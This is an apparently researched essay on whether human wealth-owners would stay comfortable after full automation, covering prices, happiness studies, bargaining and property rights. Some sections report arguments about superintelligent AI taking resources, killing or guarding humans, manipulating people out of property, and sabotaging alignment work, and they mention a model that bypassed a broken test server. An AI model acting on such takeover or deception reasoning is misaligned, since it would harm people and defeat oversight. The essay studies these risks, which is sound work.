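The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much land could generate about 20 kilowatts on average. At 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would be worth almost $8,800 a year, compared with about $570 for each person's share of world farm output. Today, much of that revenue would go to paying for the panels, and there are cheaper places to put them. But if robots could make panels for a tenth of the present price, and AI firms would buy any amount of electricity at 5 cents, a farmer would earn far more from panels than from wheat. Anyone who wanted the land for food would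 have to pay as much as the AI firms would.

Empty deserts would delay this competition, but perhaps not for long. The world now uses about 20 terawatts of energy. If that grew by 30 percent a year, in about 35 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growth would have to slow or move into space before then, but land and energy could become expensive much earlier.

How well off an owner is depends on whether her income grows faster than the prices of necessities. For example, a shareholder with an income of $60,000 might spend $15,000 of it on rent, heating and food.

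| What happens | Her income | Cost of the same rent, heating and food |
|---|---|---|
| Income grows 25% a year and these prices 10%, for ten years | $559,000 | $39,000 |
| Income grows 10% a year and these prices 25%, for eleven years | $171,000 | $175,000 |
| Income stays flat and these prices grow 60% a year, for three years | $60,000 | $61,000 |

In the middle row her income almost triples, but she can no longer afford her home, even though machine-made goods may have become very cheap. The bottom row shows a problem of transition. Prices might fall again once firms have built more power stations, but she still needs to buy food in the meantime. She could sell some shares, though their price may be low if interest rates have risen.

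Electricity already shows signs of such a squeeze. In the market serving 13 American states and Washington, D.C., the price that power stations receive for promising to be available rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $329 for 2026–27. The market's independent monitor blamed data centres for much of the increase.

Dilution is more dangerous when an owner needs something in fixed supply, such as land. If land earns a constant share of world income, rents rise as fast as the economy grows. Each time the economy doubles, an owner who loses half of her gain to others has 50 percent more income, but her rent doubles. If she starts by spending 10 percent of her income on land, after eight doublings she spends almost all of it on the same land, even though her income is about 26 times as high.

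Rents could rise even faster than this. Trammell and Patel presume that natural resources' share of income, now about 5 percent, will approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. Rents would then multiply by up to 20 times as much as output. They also think the share may stay low for a long time, and there is historical evidence for this. As land became more valuable, people found ways to grow more food on less of it, and the share is now much smaller than it was in the distant past.

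The objection is much weaker for people who own land. When AI firms bid up the price of a field, its owner gets the money. If people own all the land, high rents make people as a whole richer, but those whose wealth is in other things lose out. The medicine company's shareholder could protect herself by owning her home and putting part of her savings into land and power stations. A homeowner could still be worse off if the government taxed her land at its new market value.

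A comfortable life could plausibly become cheap once the economy has grown enough, at least for owners whose income keeps pace with rents. This is much less certain for someone who rents, holds shares in companies that do badly, and has to live through a decade in which AI firms are buying all the electricity they can get.

### Whether people can have enough

Even if comfort is cheap, owners might want more. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only because meeting those needs puts them above others. He thought relative needs might be insatiable. But he also thought people could meet their absolute needs within about a century, and would then give most of their energy to things other than making money.

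Keynes predicted in 1930 that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high by 2030, which was a good forecast. He also imagined a 15-hour working week, but people with full-time jobs still work more than twice that. Some work long hours because they enjoy it or because their rent is high, so long hours don't prove that wants are endless. But rich societies have so far found new things to want about as quickly as they have met old wants.

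The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He argued that as a society gets richer, people can easily buy more manufactured goods, so they compete harder for things that growth can't multiply, such as a house with an unspoiled view or a senior job. Much of this spending cancels out. If employers choose the best-educated tenth of applicants and everybody studies for two more years, the same people get the jobs, but everybody has paid for the extra study.

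People would still compete for homes with good views after full automation ended the competition for jobs. Automation might also change what the rich compete over. Trammell thinks some of them will compete for status by owning admired businesses or by being richer than each other, as some do now. Someone who wants to be the richest person in the world would keep saving as long as anyone else was close behind, so these people, like other patient savers, would come to own more and more of the economy.

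### What studies of income and happiness have found

Surveys offer some evidence on whether extra money eventually stops benefiting people. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily telephone survey of Americans. Respondents rated their lives on a scale from 0 to 10 and answered yes-or-no questions about their feelings the day before, such as whether they had smiled a lot or felt sad.

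People's ratings of their lives kept rising with income. Those in households earning more than $120,000 a year rated their lives 0.23 points higher than those in households earning $90,000 to $120,000. But everyday feelings stopped improving at about $75,000, and even below that level, the differences between income groups were small compared with those associated with other parts of life. Having a headache was associated with a drop in positive feelings more than four times as large as the rise associated with having roughly four times the income.

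*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) found no plateau in happiness as income rose. Killingsworth signalled 33,391 employed American adults on their phones at random moments and collected 1,725,994 reports of how they felt. They answered on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Happiness rose with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain. The slope was almost identical below and above $80,000, at 0.109 and 0.110. The participants were not a representative sample, although their incomes closely matched the census.

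Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why they disagreed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. Their paper, *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), found the plateau in Killingsworth's data, but only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent of people. Their unhappiness fell as income rose to $100,000 and hardly changed above that, perhaps because money does little for grief or depression. Among the happiest 30 percent, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it. Kahneman's earlier study had missed this because most people gave the happiest possible answers to its yes-or-no questions, so it could measure degrees of unhappiness but not of happiness.

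The effect of income is still small. Median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. That is about four doublings of income, or 1.2 points per doubling. If this trend continued far beyond the data, a thousandfold rise in income would add about 12 points, and an owner who then lost nine tenths of that new income would lose about four of those points. On this pattern, more money always helps, but people could lose most of a huge gain without becoming much less happy.

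Killingsworth later looked for a plateau among the very rich in *Money and Happiness* (2024), which compared 33,269 Americans with a wide range of incomes to two wealthy groups, of 2,129 and 49 people. The wealthy groups, whose members had millions or billions of dollars, rated their lives between 5.5 and 6 out of 7 on average, according to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024). People earning around $100,000 averaged about 4.6, and those earning about $15,000 averaged just above 4. Quartz's *Actually, it turns out that money can buy happiness* quotes his finding that the gap between wealthy and middle-income people was nearly three times the gap between middle-income and low-income people.

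He published this study himself. The group of 49 appears to come from a 1985 study of people on the Forbes list of the richest Americans, each worth more than $125 million. We can't tell from a survey whether money made these people satisfied or whether satisfied people are better at getting rich. Lottery winners provide better evidence about cause because they get their money by chance. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues describe a study of 137 winners who received about $200,000 on average. The winners were under more mental stress in the year they won, and their well-being was slightly better two years later.

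The very rich differ from everyone else in rank as well as in what they can buy. A future owner might have the purchasing power of today's billionaires in a world where thousands of people own a million times as much as she does. If today's billionaires are satisfied because they are at the top, she won't share that satisfaction.

A few studies try to separate the effects of absolute and relative income. Yu and Chen (2016), in *Income and Well-Being*, surveyed 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties. If only a person's position among their neighbours matters, people in richer counties should be no happier on average than people in poorer ones. Yu and Chen found that higher absolute and relative income both went with fewer negative emotions, but only higher relative income went with more positive ones. This suggests that an owner who mainly wants to avoid negative emotions might benefit from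 a higher absolute income even if their relative income didn't rise.

*Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, gives more support to the view that absolute income matters. As a country's output grew, people's everyday feelings and satisfaction with life both improved. Rank within a country can't explain this, since not everybody can move up at once. The study does not claim that growth caused the improvement, and neither study covers growth on the scale that full automation might bring.

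Money may make people happier largely by giving them a sense of control over their lives, which accounted for 74 percent of the link between income and happiness in Killingsworth's 2021 data. Today money brings control partly by letting people leave a bad job or landlord. An owner in an automated economy would have no job to leave, but she might depend on AI systems and institutions that she can't influence. If she felt powerless, her wealth might add less to her happiness than the same amount adds to a rich person's now.

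### Whether inequality would matter amid plenty

Trammell and Patel's essay started a debate about whether anyone should mind extreme inequality in a world of plenty. The technology analyst Ben Thompson replied in January 2026 with *AI and the Human Condition*, published in Stratechery. He argued that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, so it hardly matters who owns the robots. He thought their real worry was that people would have all they need and still resent others for having more.

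Thompson agrees that people are like this. He thinks happiness depends mostly on comparison, and that social media has made people feel worse by showing them private jets and expensive restaurants. Distance might help, since nobody would see the people who owned other galaxies. But he objects to a forecast that includes envy and leaves out the better side of human nature, such as people's wish for each other's company. He expects that wish to keep human work valuable.

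His first step has a gap, because robots that can make everything for everyone will do so only if somebody pays or their owners choose to give it away. A person with no capital and no wage cannot pay even very low prices. Zvi makes this point against people who expect markets alone to solve the problem, but he adds that a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort. The sums above support him, since in the economy that grows by 30 percent a year, a 5 percent tax on output could pay everyone $200,000 after 22 years.

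Thompson's view of happiness is also hard to reconcile with his claim that ownership wouldn't matter. If people care mostly about how they compare with others, meeting every material desire would not make them content, and a huge gap in wealth could still hurt them. The studies of income and happiness suggest that he overstates how much comparison matters, which weakens his account of human nature but strengthens his case that material plenty could satisfy people.

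Zvi reports that Patel later clarified that he objects to the inequality itself. Even if everyone could have a real income of $10 million a year, Patel thinks it would be hard to justify Google co-founder Larry Page's heirs owning galaxies. Zvi would happily accept that world. He wouldn't mind other people owning galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now and he and his loved ones didn't age or die. He also cites a review of many studies, published in Nature, which found that economic inequality is not in itself associated with poor well-being or mental health.

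Someone who wants to shape the future on a large scale could agree with Patel without envying anyone. If twenty people owned most of the universe, what happened in it would depend on what they cared about, and they might waste nearly all of it. A comfortable income would not address that concern.

Zvi worries that great wealth turns into power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who says the rational fear about inequality is that the rich will tilt elections, pay bribes for pardons and buy news media. Trammell and Patel share this concern, which is one reason they want to spread ownership of capital instead of only sending people money. A woman with $10 million a year could buy all the food, medicine and entertainment she wanted, but she could not outbid the owner of a galaxy for a government's support if he wanted her land.

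## Which goals leave room for comfortable owners

The fifth premise is that the goals of AI systems and rival owners leave room for the small share of output that a comfortable life requires. For example, someone rich enough to outbid a shareholder for her land might have no use for it. The premise can hold even if nobody else cares about her welfare, because parties who want very different amounts can often both do well.

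### A bargain between modest and unlimited wants

Suppose an owner and a rival both claim all 1,000,000 units that a future economy will produce. The rival could be a person, a state or an AI system. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning them all. If the owner loses, she still has 1 unit, about what she has today.

Suppose her satisfaction is the base-10 logarithm of what she has, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to her. Her satisfaction is 0 if she loses and has 1 unit, and 6 if she wins and has all 1,000,000, so an even gamble is worth 3. A guaranteed 1,000 units is also worth 3, so she values a certain 0.1 percent of everything as much as an even chance of having it all.

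The rival has linear utility, which means that twice as much is twice as good. Fighting is a gamble worth 500,000 units to it, while a small concession would leave it with 999,000. It would readily give up 0.1 percent to avoid a fight, and it would give up as much as half if it had to.

Both sides would do better with any deal that gives the owner between 0.1 and 50 percent than by fighting. John Nash's bargaining rule, a standard one in economics, picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which here would give her about 9 percent. Her modest wants make agreement easy but also make her a weak bargainer. An owner with linear utility, who values each extra percent equally, would refuse anything below half.

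The rival will give the owner at most her chance of winning multiplied by the total, so the deal gets worse for her as the rival gets stronger.

| Rival's chance of winning | Most it would pay to avoid a fight | Least the owner would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 units | 1,000 units |
| 90% | 100,000 units | 4 units |
| 99.9% | 1,000 units | 1.01 units |
| 99.9999% | 1 unit | slightly over 1 unit |

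If fighting would destroy nothing, a rival whose chance of winning exceeds 99.9 percent no longer gains by giving the owner 0.1 percent of everything. A smaller gift might still be worthwhile until, in the last row, the rival has no reason to offer her more than she would have after losing. The prospect of a destructive war helps her, because if war would destroy 1 percent of everything, even a rival that was certain to win would do better by giving her anything up to 1 percent instead of fighting.

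The rival's chances of winning may also change after the deal. An AI system that agrees to share when the odds are even could be almost certain of winning twenty years later, and it would then have no selfish reason to keep paying. The owner needs either a way to bind the rival in advance or a rival that wants to keep its word.

### Whether abundance makes people less greedy

Drexler (2024), an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, applies similar reasoning to companies and states in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He argues that the prospect of a huge increase in resources would weaken the motive to fight over them. He calls a future "Paretotopian" if almost everyone is better off than now and almost nobody is worse off.

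He imagines two actors with logarithmic utility who each hold half of all resources. One of them can settle for half of the future total or try to grab 90 percent, but a failed grab starts a conflict that leaves it with only what it has now. If total resources are about to grow by 50 percent, the grab is worth trying when its chance of success is above 41 percent. If they are about to grow a thousandfold, the chance has to be above 92 percent. Getting 90 percent instead of half adds the same utility in both cases, but the actor loses far more from a failed grab in the second.

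Drexler notes that this depends on the actors making a single decision about the whole expansion. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and the actors might compete over each one as it comes. If they start each round with equal shares, trying to grab 90 percent is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 54 percent. Abundance therefore deters a company much less if it thinks only about next year's lead.

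Drexler also accepts that some people value power over others, which growth can't give everyone. He asserts that defences could keep unequal actors safe from each other, but defers the argument for this. That is a large gap, because a weak owner's bargain depends on how much others would lose by attacking her.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider how to divide resources between people and machine minds that could have experiences and interests of their own. Some of these minds might get far more well-being from the same resources than a person could. Someone who wants as much well-being in the world as possible would then want to give them everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving them 99.99 percent and people 0.01 percent, which that person would consider about 99.99 percent as good. They think ordinary people might also find that split more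 than 90 percent as good as having everything themselves, because the total would be so large.

The second figure requires people's wants to be close to satiable. In an economy a million times as large as today's, 0.01 percent is 100 times what people have now. If their satisfaction is logarithmic and starts from zero at today's level, that is only a third as good as having everything. For 0.01 percent to be 90 percent as good, the economy would have to be 10^40 times its current size. The Sun puts out about 20 trillion times as much energy as the world now uses, and a galaxy of 100 billion such stars would supply only about 10^24 times as much. An owner who mainly wants comfort could be delighted with 100 times what she has, but one who wants to settle galaxies would feel that she had lost nearly everything.

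Shulman and Bostrom think the arrangement is harder to maintain than to describe. They suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold it and that design their successors to want the same. This would address the problem of a rival becoming powerful enough to break its promises, but it raises the ethical question of whether anyone may engineer a mind to consent to having only a small claim on the future.

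### AI systems that serve the owner or want little

An AI system aligned with the shareholder has no competing use for her resources, and she gains as it becomes more capable. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people could increase their effective control by handing decisions to aligned AI, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. The shareholder would have trouble with systems aligned with someone else. If a rival wants to fill the universe with happy minds, an AI system aligned with him will pursue the same goal and will always have a use for her land.

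An AI system whose wants can be fully satisfied would leave more resources for everybody. Shulman and Bostrom mention minds that want there to be at least fourteen stars, or want someone to press a particular red button at least once. An AI system with such wants could satisfy them and leave people almost everything.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that a world of satiable AI systems would last. If a company built a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any person) that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Training on hard problems also rewards persistence. He cites an OpenAI model that got around a broken server during a security test to get the answer.

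He adds two more technical reasons. A system built to minimize its own effort might find that the easiest way to achieve its goal is to build another system without that limit. And if training gives a system a hundred different goals, at least one will probably be open-ended, so the system can always do slightly better with more energy.

Commercial pressure makes it plausible that somebody will build an insatiable AI system, but it is much weaker evidence that every capable system will be insatiable. Yudkowsky's example of persistence is Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn but doesn't try to acquire anything outside the game. A company can profit from an AI system that works relentlessly on its task and stops when it is done. If such systems controlled most resources first, they might be able to contain an insatiable one.

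Even an AI system that is easily satisfied might have a reason to kill people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than guarding against every rival they might create. Carl Shulman, who co-proposed the 99.99 percent split, replies in the comments that several AI police officers per person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive. If he is right, an easily satisfied system would need only a slight preference for human survival to choose policing over killing, and owners would live comfortably but under guard.

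### Insatiable systems that care a little or keep to rules

An insatiable AI system loses something by leaving people anything. Yudkowsky calculates the loss from sparing the Earth's sunlight. Such a system might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), and would need to leave a gap for light to reach us. The Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so the gap would reduce the energy the system collects by that fraction.

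Paul Christiano thinks an AI system would give up so little by sparing people that slight concern for them could be enough to save them. In a comment under Soares's post, he guesses that the system would gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. The main drawback of sparing people would be a delay, which he estimates at about a month, because building as fast as possible would wreck the climate and other conditions that people need.

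A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is roughly $100. People spend far more than that on things they care about only slightly, including wild animals they will never see and gods they don't believe in. Christiano estimates that humans would devote well over a millionth of their resources to helping weaker creatures get what those creatures want, so he finds it odd to be confident that an AI system would care a million times less than we do.

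He gives some reasons why it might care. AI systems learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and during training they benefit from being kind to people or at least appearing to be. If a system ends up with many loosely connected preferences, there are many chances for one of them to favour human survival. He takes seriously the counterargument that continued training could remove kindness, since evolution stopped shaping humans while they were still fairly stupid, but developers keep training AI systems as they become more intelligent. He thinks this would happen only if kindness were a disadvantage in training.

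An AI system that cared only slightly about people might not give an owner the life they expect. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts. That is almost four times the 100 terawatts that would give 10 billion people a generous supply of energy, but only a five-hundredth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A system willing to give up a trillionth of its income could keep everyone warm and fed in artificial habitats, if moving them there took few resources. It would not leave a gap in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach the Earth, so an owner could have a comfortable apartment with artificial light but could not live by a sunlit beach.

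Soares objects that an AI system's concern for people might also take the wrong form. In his reply to Christiano, he says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if he could spend the same $5 on helping them grow into creatures capable of friendship. An AI system might similarly prefer to change people into something it liked better. It might also grant wishes so literally that only the people who worded theirs most carefully survived.

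An AI system that cared about well-being in general could be just as bad for an owner. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one person needs for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. A system that valued a month of life equally for a person and a digital mind could create 120 times as much value by spending the energy on the digital minds. The owner is protected if the system is especially fond of existing people, or is willing to let them decide how they live.

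These objections mean that owners couldn't rely on an AI's slight concern for people to protect them, but they don't show that AIs would lack this concern or that it would usually go wrong. Everyone is reasoning from one example of a highly intelligent species. Christiano himself thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, so he doesn't think owners could safely count on kindness.

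An insatiable AI system might instead care nothing for people but follow certain rules, such as never taking property without consent. Its training or legal restraints might lead it to do so. A rule like this protects people in proportion to what they own. The shareholder could refuse to sell her house, and the system would have to build around it. Someone with no property would get nothing, whereas an AI system with a little concern for people might feed both that person and the shareholder.

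An AI system that respected property rights could still bid up the price of food, so an owner without land or power stations could go hungry.

### Insatiable systems with no such restraint

An AI with no concern for people or respect for rules would not spare people just because doing so took few of its resources. Yudkowsky compares asking such an AI for Earth's sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault would say no, even though $77 is the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output.

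Several readers objected to the comparison. One estimated that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, enough for 1.3 million gifts of $77. But he chooses causes he values, and a stranger could not expect a gift just because he can afford it. Another reader pointed out that people would be asking to keep something they already have, which seems more reasonable than asking for money. Both objections could be good reasons to expect mercy from Arnault, but they depend on his having ordinary human feelings, and Yudkowsky is arguing about an AI system that has none.

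Trade might not save people either. The principle of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky replies that this assumes both countries go on existing. If an AI system can produce more with the sunlight than people can offer in exchange for it, taking the sunlight is more profitable than trading. Horses could still pull carts after cars were invented, but their work was often worth less than their food.

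Owners could then rely only on how much AI systems would lose by fighting them. Their position might be fairly strong while the systems still depended on human-run power stations, and would weaken as the systems became able to do without those stations. During the comfortable years before that, an owner could infer very little from her comfort about how long it would last.

Christiano thinks complete indifference is a less likely cause of human extinction than war between AI systems. In a war, finishing a factory a few days earlier might decide who gets most of the resources, even if it hardly changes the total. A system that would accept a month's delay to spare people in peacetime might not do so when a rival was about to attack.

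### When careful owners compete with reckless ones

People might also lose control through competition, without a war. In the online debate about gradual disempowerment, one defender of the idea describes two teams of people and AI systems, both with people in charge at first. The reckless team asks its AI systems to make it as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The careful team asks for the same but requires that its people be sure to stay in charge. Whichever team is more powerful at the end of the week survives. The defender predicts that the reckless team will win and that its people will no longer be in charge.

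A critic replied that the careful team's AI systems could seek power exactly as the reckless team's would. They would only have to keep their people alive, which would take very few resources, and let those people decide how to use the resources in the end. The careful team would then have an almost even chance of winning. The critic also questioned why the loser must disappear, and expected few people to choose the reckless strategy, since they would lose their own power by doing so.

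The critic then considered what would happen if nobody yet knew how to align AI systems. Suppose the careful team is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind its rival to three months ahead, and it spends a month on safety work. It can then win only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a one in three chance. If the safety work succeeds half the time, the team's chance of winning with aligned AI systems falls from one in two to one in six, a severe but one-time loss.

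The defender expects keeping people in charge to remain costly. Even if an AI system is aligned, its owners need evidence that it is, and good evidence could remain expensive to collect. An aligned system might also offer to build a successor that would win the competition but has only a 90 percent chance of being aligned. If people accept ten such offers in a row, the chance that every successor is aligned is about 35 percent.

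If a careful team and its rival start with equal resources and growth continues for long enough, it matters a great deal whether the careful team loses half of its resources once or always grows slightly more slowly than its rival.

| Cost to the careful team | Its resources compared with the rival's after the rival doubles ten times | After the rival doubles 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Half of its resources, once | 50% | 50% |
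| 1% slower growth, permanently | 93% | 50% |
| 10% slower growth, permanently | 50% | 0.1% |

Keeping people comfortable should act much like a one-time expense. Suppose it takes 5 percent of the careful team's output at first and slows its growth by the same percentage. If people's needs stay fixed, that share falls to 2.5 percent after the team's output doubles, then 1.25 percent after it doubles again, and so on. The team ends up only about 7 percent behind its rival, however long growth continues. But if people insist on checking a fixed fraction of all decisions, the cost of supervision grows with the economy and the team keeps falling further behind.

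The critic has the stronger argument about feeding and housing people, but the defender raises a serious point about supervision. Whether supervision stays expensive depends on how far people can trust AI systems to check each other. Davidson expects fairly well aligned systems to help improve alignment further, which would make supervision cheaper over time. Badly aligned systems might sabotage that work. He thinks the state in between, where systems stay slightly misaligned, may be unstable.

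The careful team can fall behind without becoming poor. If it grows 10 percent more slowly than its rival, it still doubles its resources 90 times while the rival doubles its own 100 times. Its people stop being comfortable only if the rival attacks them or uses up something they can't replace.

The critic's reply rests on an assumption that Christiano calls "strategy stealing", after a term from game theory. The assumption is that whatever plan an AI system could use to gain influence over the future, people with similar resources could use a matching plan, with AI systems of their own. If so, a group of owners with 1 percent of all resources could keep roughly 1 percent.

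The assumption requires AI systems that work as well for people as they would for themselves. Davidson describes a pessimistic scenario in which an owner can stay competitive only by using systems that divert more than 99 percent of what they produce to their own ends. Copying a successful strategy would then add far more to the AI systems' resources than to the owner's.

Some advantages are also impossible to copy. For example, Davidson says that if a majority vote decided how to use the stars, a minority couldn't win by imitating the majority. Owners also have bodies that a rival could harm. If a rival's factories made the air unbreathable, a shareholder who built just as many factories would still suffocate. Davidson suggests that, in the worst case, people could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed above them, and take charge of the resources later. They would keep their share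 of the world's wealth, but they might live miserably until then.

### How the goals of owners and AI systems combine

The outcomes below assume that AI systems have become far more capable than people.

| Goal of the AI systems | Goal of the owner | Living standard | Share of wealth | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the owner | Comfort | High | Shrinks if she spends more than others do | Kept, mostly through her AI systems |
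| Aligned with the owner | Insatiable | High unless a conflict ruins it | Roughly kept if supervision stays cheap | Kept, but other owners contest it |
| Satiable | Comfort | High if the systems tolerate people | Could stay large | Limited if the systems guard people |
| Satiable | Insatiable | High if the systems tolerate people | Could grow at other owners' expense | Other owners and wary AI systems limit it |
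| Insatiable, with some concern for people | Comfort | Possibly high, in a form the systems choose | Tiny | Little |
| Insatiable, with some concern for people | Insatiable | Possibly high, but she wants far more | Tiny | Little |
| Insatiable, but respects property | Comfort | High if her income keeps up with prices | Probably shrinks | Limited to her own property |
| Insatiable, but respects property | Insatiable | High if she owns scarce resources | Kept only if she saves and invests as well as the systems do | Limited to her own property |
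| Insatiable, with neither restraint | Comfort | High only while fighting her is costly | Falls to nothing | Lost |
| Insatiable, with neither restraint | Insatiable | High only while fighting her is costly, and she may fight sooner | Falls to nothing unless she wins early | Lost unless she wins early |

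## Whether property claims would still be honoured

A rule against taking property without consent protects the medicine company's shareholder from an AI system only while the system follows it. Her wealth also depends on the sixth premise, that courts and governments continue to honour property claims. AI systems might ignore those claims and take what people own, but so might governments and other people, who have often done so without AI.

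### Why AI systems might keep to property law

People might not need machines to share their values if everyone kept to the same law. In *Prefer law to values*, Hanson (2009) compares the distant future to retiring abroad. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she looks for low prices and neighbours who won't rob her, and doesn't much care whether they share her values. Hanson thinks people will be in her position once machines are vastly more capable than humans. If the machines deal with people under the same law they use among themselves, people's savings should buy a comfortable life in a strange and very rich world. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act very differently.

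*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that machines that wanted above all to please people would do far more for them than machines that merely traded with them. Hanson could agree and still prefer to rely on law, because people know how to write laws but don't yet know how to give a machine a particular wish. A bigger problem for him is that the retiree in his analogy has neighbours who are about as clever as she is, and their police protect her. He needs to explain why machines that could easily rob people would protect them instead.

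*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response to Hanson, treats law as a commitment by everyone in a large group to side with the victim of any theft. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must win over members who hold most of the group's power, and each recruit may report the plot. If a plot needs 1,000 members and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about one in 23,000. If three AI systems hold most of the power, one of them has to persuade only two others, and the chance that neither reports the plot is 98 percent. People's property is therefore safer when many independent systems share power, but ten million copies of one system that always reach the same decision offer no more protection than a single copy.

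Those who seize others' property also have to worry that theirs will be seized next. Guive asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's property, which is worth about $1 trillion. They could amend the Constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that everyone else would wonder who was next and would stop working and investing. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason not to take people's property.

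How strong this reason is depends on how much people own. Suppose people hold a fraction h of all wealth, and AI systems take it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each system's wealth is then multiplied by 1/(1 − h). If the theft also adds a probability p that the system will later lose everything, it can expect to have

(1 − p)/(1 − h)

times its original wealth. The theft pays only if p is smaller than h. When people own half of everything, AI systems that care only about their average wealth would accept almost an even chance of losing it all later. When people own 0.1 percent, an added risk of just over one in a thousand is enough to put them off. Dilution shrinks an owner's share, but on this argument it also makes her less worth robbing.

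In online debates about whether superintelligent systems would rob people, one defender of property rights expects AI systems to differ widely in ability. More capable systems need more computing power, so firms will use the cheapest system that can do each job, and some may be hardly more capable than a person. A plan to rob the least productive would then also threaten many AI systems, and they would find it hard to agree on where to stop.

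### Whether people are an easy exception

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Guive in AXRP's episode 48 (2026), suggested that if AI systems began ignoring property claims, they would have an obvious place to stop. In his view, property rights are useful because they encourage owners to do useful things, so once people do nothing useful, AI systems could ignore their claims and still honour those of everyone who works.

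Guive replied that each generation of AI systems will itself become obsolete while still owning what it has saved, so a rule that the obsolete lose their property would threaten those systems too. This argument works only if AI progress continues and old systems can't keep up with new ones. Filan thought AI systems would be easier to upgrade than human brains, and Guive asked why people couldn't be upgraded too. Perhaps they could, but an owner might then have to let somebody alter her mind to keep her property. Critics in the online debates add that progress may eventually end. AI systems that could foresee every remaining change might know that they wouldn't later lose their own property in the same way.

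Guive's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921 that took over Russian industry, seized crops and banned private trade. Industrial output fell by about 80 percent, the grain harvest by about 40 percent, and the populations of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 percent. The civil war Russia was fighting at the time explains some of these declines. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who ran the farms and factories, whereas the medicine company's shareholder runs nothing, so the company would make as much medicine as before if somebody deleted her shares.

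The closure of the English monasteries is a closer precedent. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed about 800 religious houses, took their land and sold much of it to the gentry. Investment did not collapse, and the buyers felt secure enough to build country houses on the sites, because landowners outside the Church had little reason to expect that the Crown would take their land too. The Crown took more religious property a few years later but left the gentry's land alone.

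*Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that theft is a greater danger when a clean line separates the victims from everyone else, because potential thieves expect others to join them and each can treat the theft as a special case that nobody will repeat. People would therefore be safer among many kinds of AI systems and mixtures of human and machine, all under one legal system.

Guive accepts that his argument can fail. He thinks the British colonisation of Tasmania is the clearest case in which taking everything from a people benefited those who took it. The Tasmanians had been cut off for about 12,000 years and had no authorities to negotiate with. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on the beach, but because both work under the same law, it doesn't rob him. So Guive expects people's property to be safest if AI systems join the economy gradually.

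Guive is most worried about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without needing more chips. A system that pulled far ahead of all others this way would have no one to trade with and no reason to fear that its own property would be taken next. Whether an explosion happens depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Guive thinks there is about a one-half probability that r has been above 1 in recent years. But he puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 percent, because researchers would have to do without new chips and outside data.

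AI systems that own property might leave human owners' property alone for fear that their own would be taken next. This fear is a good reason to expect restraint if the systems are varied and can't easily separate human owners from other owners, but a weak one if a few similar systems hold most of the power.

### Losing property without theft

An AI system might be able to take people's property without stealing it. *On owning galaxies* argues that even a system that nominally respected property could find a way to get people to sign theirs away in a legally binding contract. Others add that it could use misleading advertising and small print, or lobby legislators to change the rules.

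English villagers lost property lawfully through the enclosures, which turned common land and open fields into private farms. Parliament passed more than 5,200 enclosure acts between 1604 and 1914, covering about a fifth of England. Many families lost the right to graze a cow or gather firewood and had to live on wages. Farms became more productive, and later generations were much richer, but those gains didn't help the labourers who had lost out.

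Small losses could also ruin an owner. Suppose she makes 100 deals a year with AI traders, and each leaves her 0.1 percent poorer than a fair price would have. No single deal would look like fraud to a court, but she would lose about 9.5 percent of her wealth a year. After ten years she would have 37 percent of what she would otherwise have had.

She has some defences, though. An aligned AI adviser could negotiate for her, and if she held an index fund she would need to make very few deals. Courts already refuse to enforce some contracts with children or with people who signed under undue influence, and they could extend this protection to people who bargain with far abler machines. She could also put her wealth in a trust whose assets she has no power to sell. That would protect her from bad bargains but leave her with even less control over her property.

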